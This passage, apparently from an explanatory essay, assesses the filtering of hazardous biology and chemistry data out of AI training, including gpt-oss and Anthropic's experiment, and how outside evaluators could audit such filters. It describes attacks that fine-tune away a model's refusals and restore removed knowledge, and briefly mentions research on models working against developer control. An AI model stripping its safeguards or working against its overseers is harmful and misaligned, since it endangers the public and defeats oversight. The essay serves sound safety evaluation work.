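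Chen and colleagues measured the effect of filtering in the right way, by training pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text with the same number of documents. The filtered model scored 2.9 points lower on WMDP, while its scores on harmless biology and chemistry, general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. The results for mathematics were too noisy to interpret.

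The drop on WMDP is less certain than the published error of ±0.4 points on each score suggests. Even if the test used all 3,668 questions, the choice of questions alone would give a score of 33.7% a standard error of about 0.8 points. The ±0.4 must therefore measure something narrower, which the post doesn't explain. The drop is probably real, because much of the error from the choice of questions cancels when two models answer the same ones. But Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported the drop at one of them, which may make the filter look slightly better than it is.

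They don't report how much text the filter removed. This omission matters because an accurate classifier can still discard a lot of harmless text when harmful documents are rare. Suppose a filter catches 94% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, its F1 score is 0.94. If only one training document in a thousand is harmful, the same filter flags about 64 harmless documents for every harmful one it catches. A higher threshold would discard less harmless text but let more harmful documents through.

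The post also doesn't say whether any Claude model that customers use was trained on data filtered this way. Chen and colleagues did not establish how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning.

### The filter behind gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the training data for the two open-weight gpt-oss models it released. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the filtering in two sentences. OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology-related datasets by about half.

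To test whether the filtering had any effect, the researchers gave the larger gpt-oss model and o4-mini the same training to remove refusals, then compared them. o4-mini is a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability, whose biology data OpenAI had not filtered in the same way. If the filtering had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

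This result mainly reflects the halving, because that is the difference the researchers give between the two models' biology data. If o4-mini's data had also gone through the CBRN filters, their effect would have been the same in both models, so the comparison would not have shown it. The two models may also differ in many other ways, whereas in each of Anthropic's pairs only the data differed. The small effect of halving is unsurprising, since a model can learn most common facts from the remaining half. O'Brien and colleagues saw much larger effects when they removed nearly every document they could find on the hazardous topics.

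The OpenAI researchers suggest that the result may be good news in one respect, because attackers might gain little from training gpt-oss on the biology text missing from its original training data. This inference is reasonable for ordinary biology but much weaker for the documents that the CBRN filters removed, because the comparison may not have tested their absence.

### Attacking gpt-oss before release

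Most of the paper is about how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. It assumes the attacker is technically skilled, can collect specialised data and has a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. By comparison, the main attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50.

OpenAI's researchers played this role using the company's own reinforcement learning system, which rewards a model for good answers. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web and gave it specialised material, including WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions.

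OpenAI ran four biology tests itself, along with tests based on hacking competitions and simulated networks. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI had already judged that o3 had not reached "High" capability, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model hadn't reached High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

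On one of the biology tests, which requires long written answers, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored higher than the human experts. Some of that gain came from the extra training and the browser, so the test can't measure how much knowledge the released model already had.

This kind of test is more useful than a WMDP score for deciding whether to release a model, because it estimates what a capable attacker would end up with. But it is a poor test of removal, because a model with a browser can look up facts that the filter excluded. The WMDP questions could no longer measure the filter's effect either, because OpenAI had used them for training.

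### What outside reviewers saw

SecureBio took part in a separate evaluation, using the three tests of laboratory and pathogen knowledge and the open-answer test that it has since used on newer models. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. This was useful independent evidence of what gpt-oss could do, but like OpenAI's own tests, the evaluation included no version of gpt-oss trained without the filter.

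METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the fine-tuning method under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR and other outside reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini after similar fine-tuning. OpenAI asked for testing suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. The review did not cover the data filter or whether OpenAI should release the model.

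METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, but METR counted eight, perhaps because it considered another only partly met. The review improved the evidence. METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten human experts. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models.

METR considered one recommendation, for clear criteria for "High" capability, only partly met. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them or its reasoning. Outsiders could therefore check that the tests were sensible but not whether the scores justified OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI also had METR remove a passage comparing the published paper with the earlier draft, saying that drafts were confidential. METR states that its conclusions didn't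 change.

### What developers withhold, and why

The two companies' accounts are easier to judge beside the academic one.

| | Anthropic's experiment | gpt-oss | *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material removed | Documents on CBRN weapons | CBRN content and about half of several biology datasets | Documents on hazardous biology |
| Amount removed | Not stated | No figure for the CBRN filters | 8.4% of documents in the main training text, with the strictest filter |
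| Test of the filter's effect | Paired models, on WMDP | Comparison with o4-mini | Filtered and unfiltered models, on WMDP and two related tests |
| Attempt to restore knowledge | None | Fine-tuning, with a web browser | Fine-tuning and several other attacks |
| Use in a released model | Not stated | Yes | Yes, in research models |

O'Brien and colleagues could be more open partly because, as they explain in their summary of the work, the knowledge they filtered out was a proxy and wasn't unsafe in itself. A company that filters dangerous material can't responsibly publish the same details.

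Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information about the company's safety work. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, including information about training. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold the removed documents, and perhaps the classifier too, since an attacker could use it to find similar documents. That risk is a weak reason to withhold the percentage of text removed, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from it.

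Companies keep much more secret for commercial reasons. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores companies on disclosure, gives OpenAI a zero on whether it names its largest public sources of training data. A company that won't name its sources is unlikely to explain in detail what it removed from them. But it could publish the share of documents removed without revealing the size of the collection or where it came from.

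Developers of open-weight models have the most to gain from data filtering, but O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, wrote in a 2025 forum post that he hadn't seen much about it from open-source developers.

By August 2026, filtering was established enough that GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* listed it as one of five current practices, along with monitoring, control over who can use a model, evaluation before deployment, and techniques applied after the main training. Unlearning has no category of its own but would presumably belong in the last of these. Since the practices work at different stages, a developer may consider a partly effective filter worthwhile if monitoring can catch some of the misuse it doesn't prevent. This reasoning doesn't apply to an open-weight model running on someone else's computer, because the developer can't monitor it.

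### Checking a filter without publishing its data

An outside evaluator who works inside the company could examine the data and publish only summary figures. The obvious approach is to read a random sample of the text that the filter kept. If none of n documents is hazardous, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the share of hazardous documents is below about:

3 ÷ n

If evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen documents and found no hazardous ones, the upper limit on the hazardous share would be 0.1%. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* kept about 375 million documents, so up to 375,000 hazardous ones could remain. Random sampling can detect a filter that has failed badly, but it can't show that a filter has removed rare hazardous documents.

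The evaluator would learn more by bringing a private list of papers that specialists consider hazardous and running the company's filter on them. If the filter caught all 300 papers on such a list, it would probably miss fewer than 1% of papers of that kind. The list has to stay private because a company that saw it in advance could adjust the filter to catch those papers. The evaluator would also need to run the filter on ordinary biology papers, since a filter that removed everything would get a perfect score on the hazardous ones.

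Anthropic's failed two-step filter shows why the evaluator should also test the resulting model, ideally by comparing it with a model trained in the same way on unfiltered text. Training a second version of a company's largest model could double the cost of training, so comparing two smaller models would be more realistic, although filtering might have a different effect at full size. The evaluator could then fine-tune the filtered model on private hazardous texts and report how much training it took to restore the knowledge. Reporting these results would not require anyone to publish a hazardous document.

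Readers would still have to trust the company and the evaluator on several points. The company might have used a different filter on the full collection from the one it showed the evaluator, or changed the model after the test. OpenAI, for example, ran its gpt-oss tests on a near-final version and warns that the scores aren't exactly comparable with those in the model card. Anyone can repeat some of those tests on the released weights, but this may be impossible with a closed model. In October 2026, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that reproducing a test may require access to the weights and that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

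### The access agreements of 2026

Outside testers have usually examined models, not training data. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, and those groups' tests of GPT-5 covered areas including laboratory planning and hacking. Such tests can show that a model is dangerous, but not why a safe-looking model scored low.

Two agreements announced in late 2026 give some evaluators much deeper access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks in its offices and internal tools similar to those its own risk assessors use. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories. METR can disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

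OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and involved four organisations. Assessors can access model versions, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs, according to the announcement as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can request redactions and delays before publication.

The detailed terms differ between the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, but they can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce accepts no payment. It can't publish results on models that OpenAI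 uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say the company has fallen short of this. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

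OpenAI's agreements do not cover the removal of hazardous knowledge. Apollo is studying whether models work against their developers' control, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. At OpenAI, METR is studying misbehaviour during a large training run and the systems that monitor models. Goodfire is analysing models' internal workings to help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

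Anthropic's agreement with METR isn't specifically about removal either, though the broader access it provides might allow METR to examine removal. The assessment METR published in November 2026 was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. SecureBio, which has more relevant expertise in biology, also evaluates Anthropic's models, but Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish.

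If either company extended its agreement to knowledge removal, the publication terms could restrict the results that readers need. The company would probably never release its unfiltered comparison model. Under a rule like the one Transluce accepted, an assessor could test that model but couldn't publish its score, so the public would see only the filtered model's result. Anthropic might also treat the amount of text removed as confidential training information.

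In its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR did list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter dated December 4, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report because it could help competitors, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

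A report on knowledge removal should be easier to publish than one on the speed of AI research, because its main results would not help a competitor much. Those results would be test scores with and without filtering, the share of known hazardous papers that the filter caught, and the resources needed to restore the knowledge. A company could agree before the assessment begins to let the evaluator publish them regardless of the outcome.
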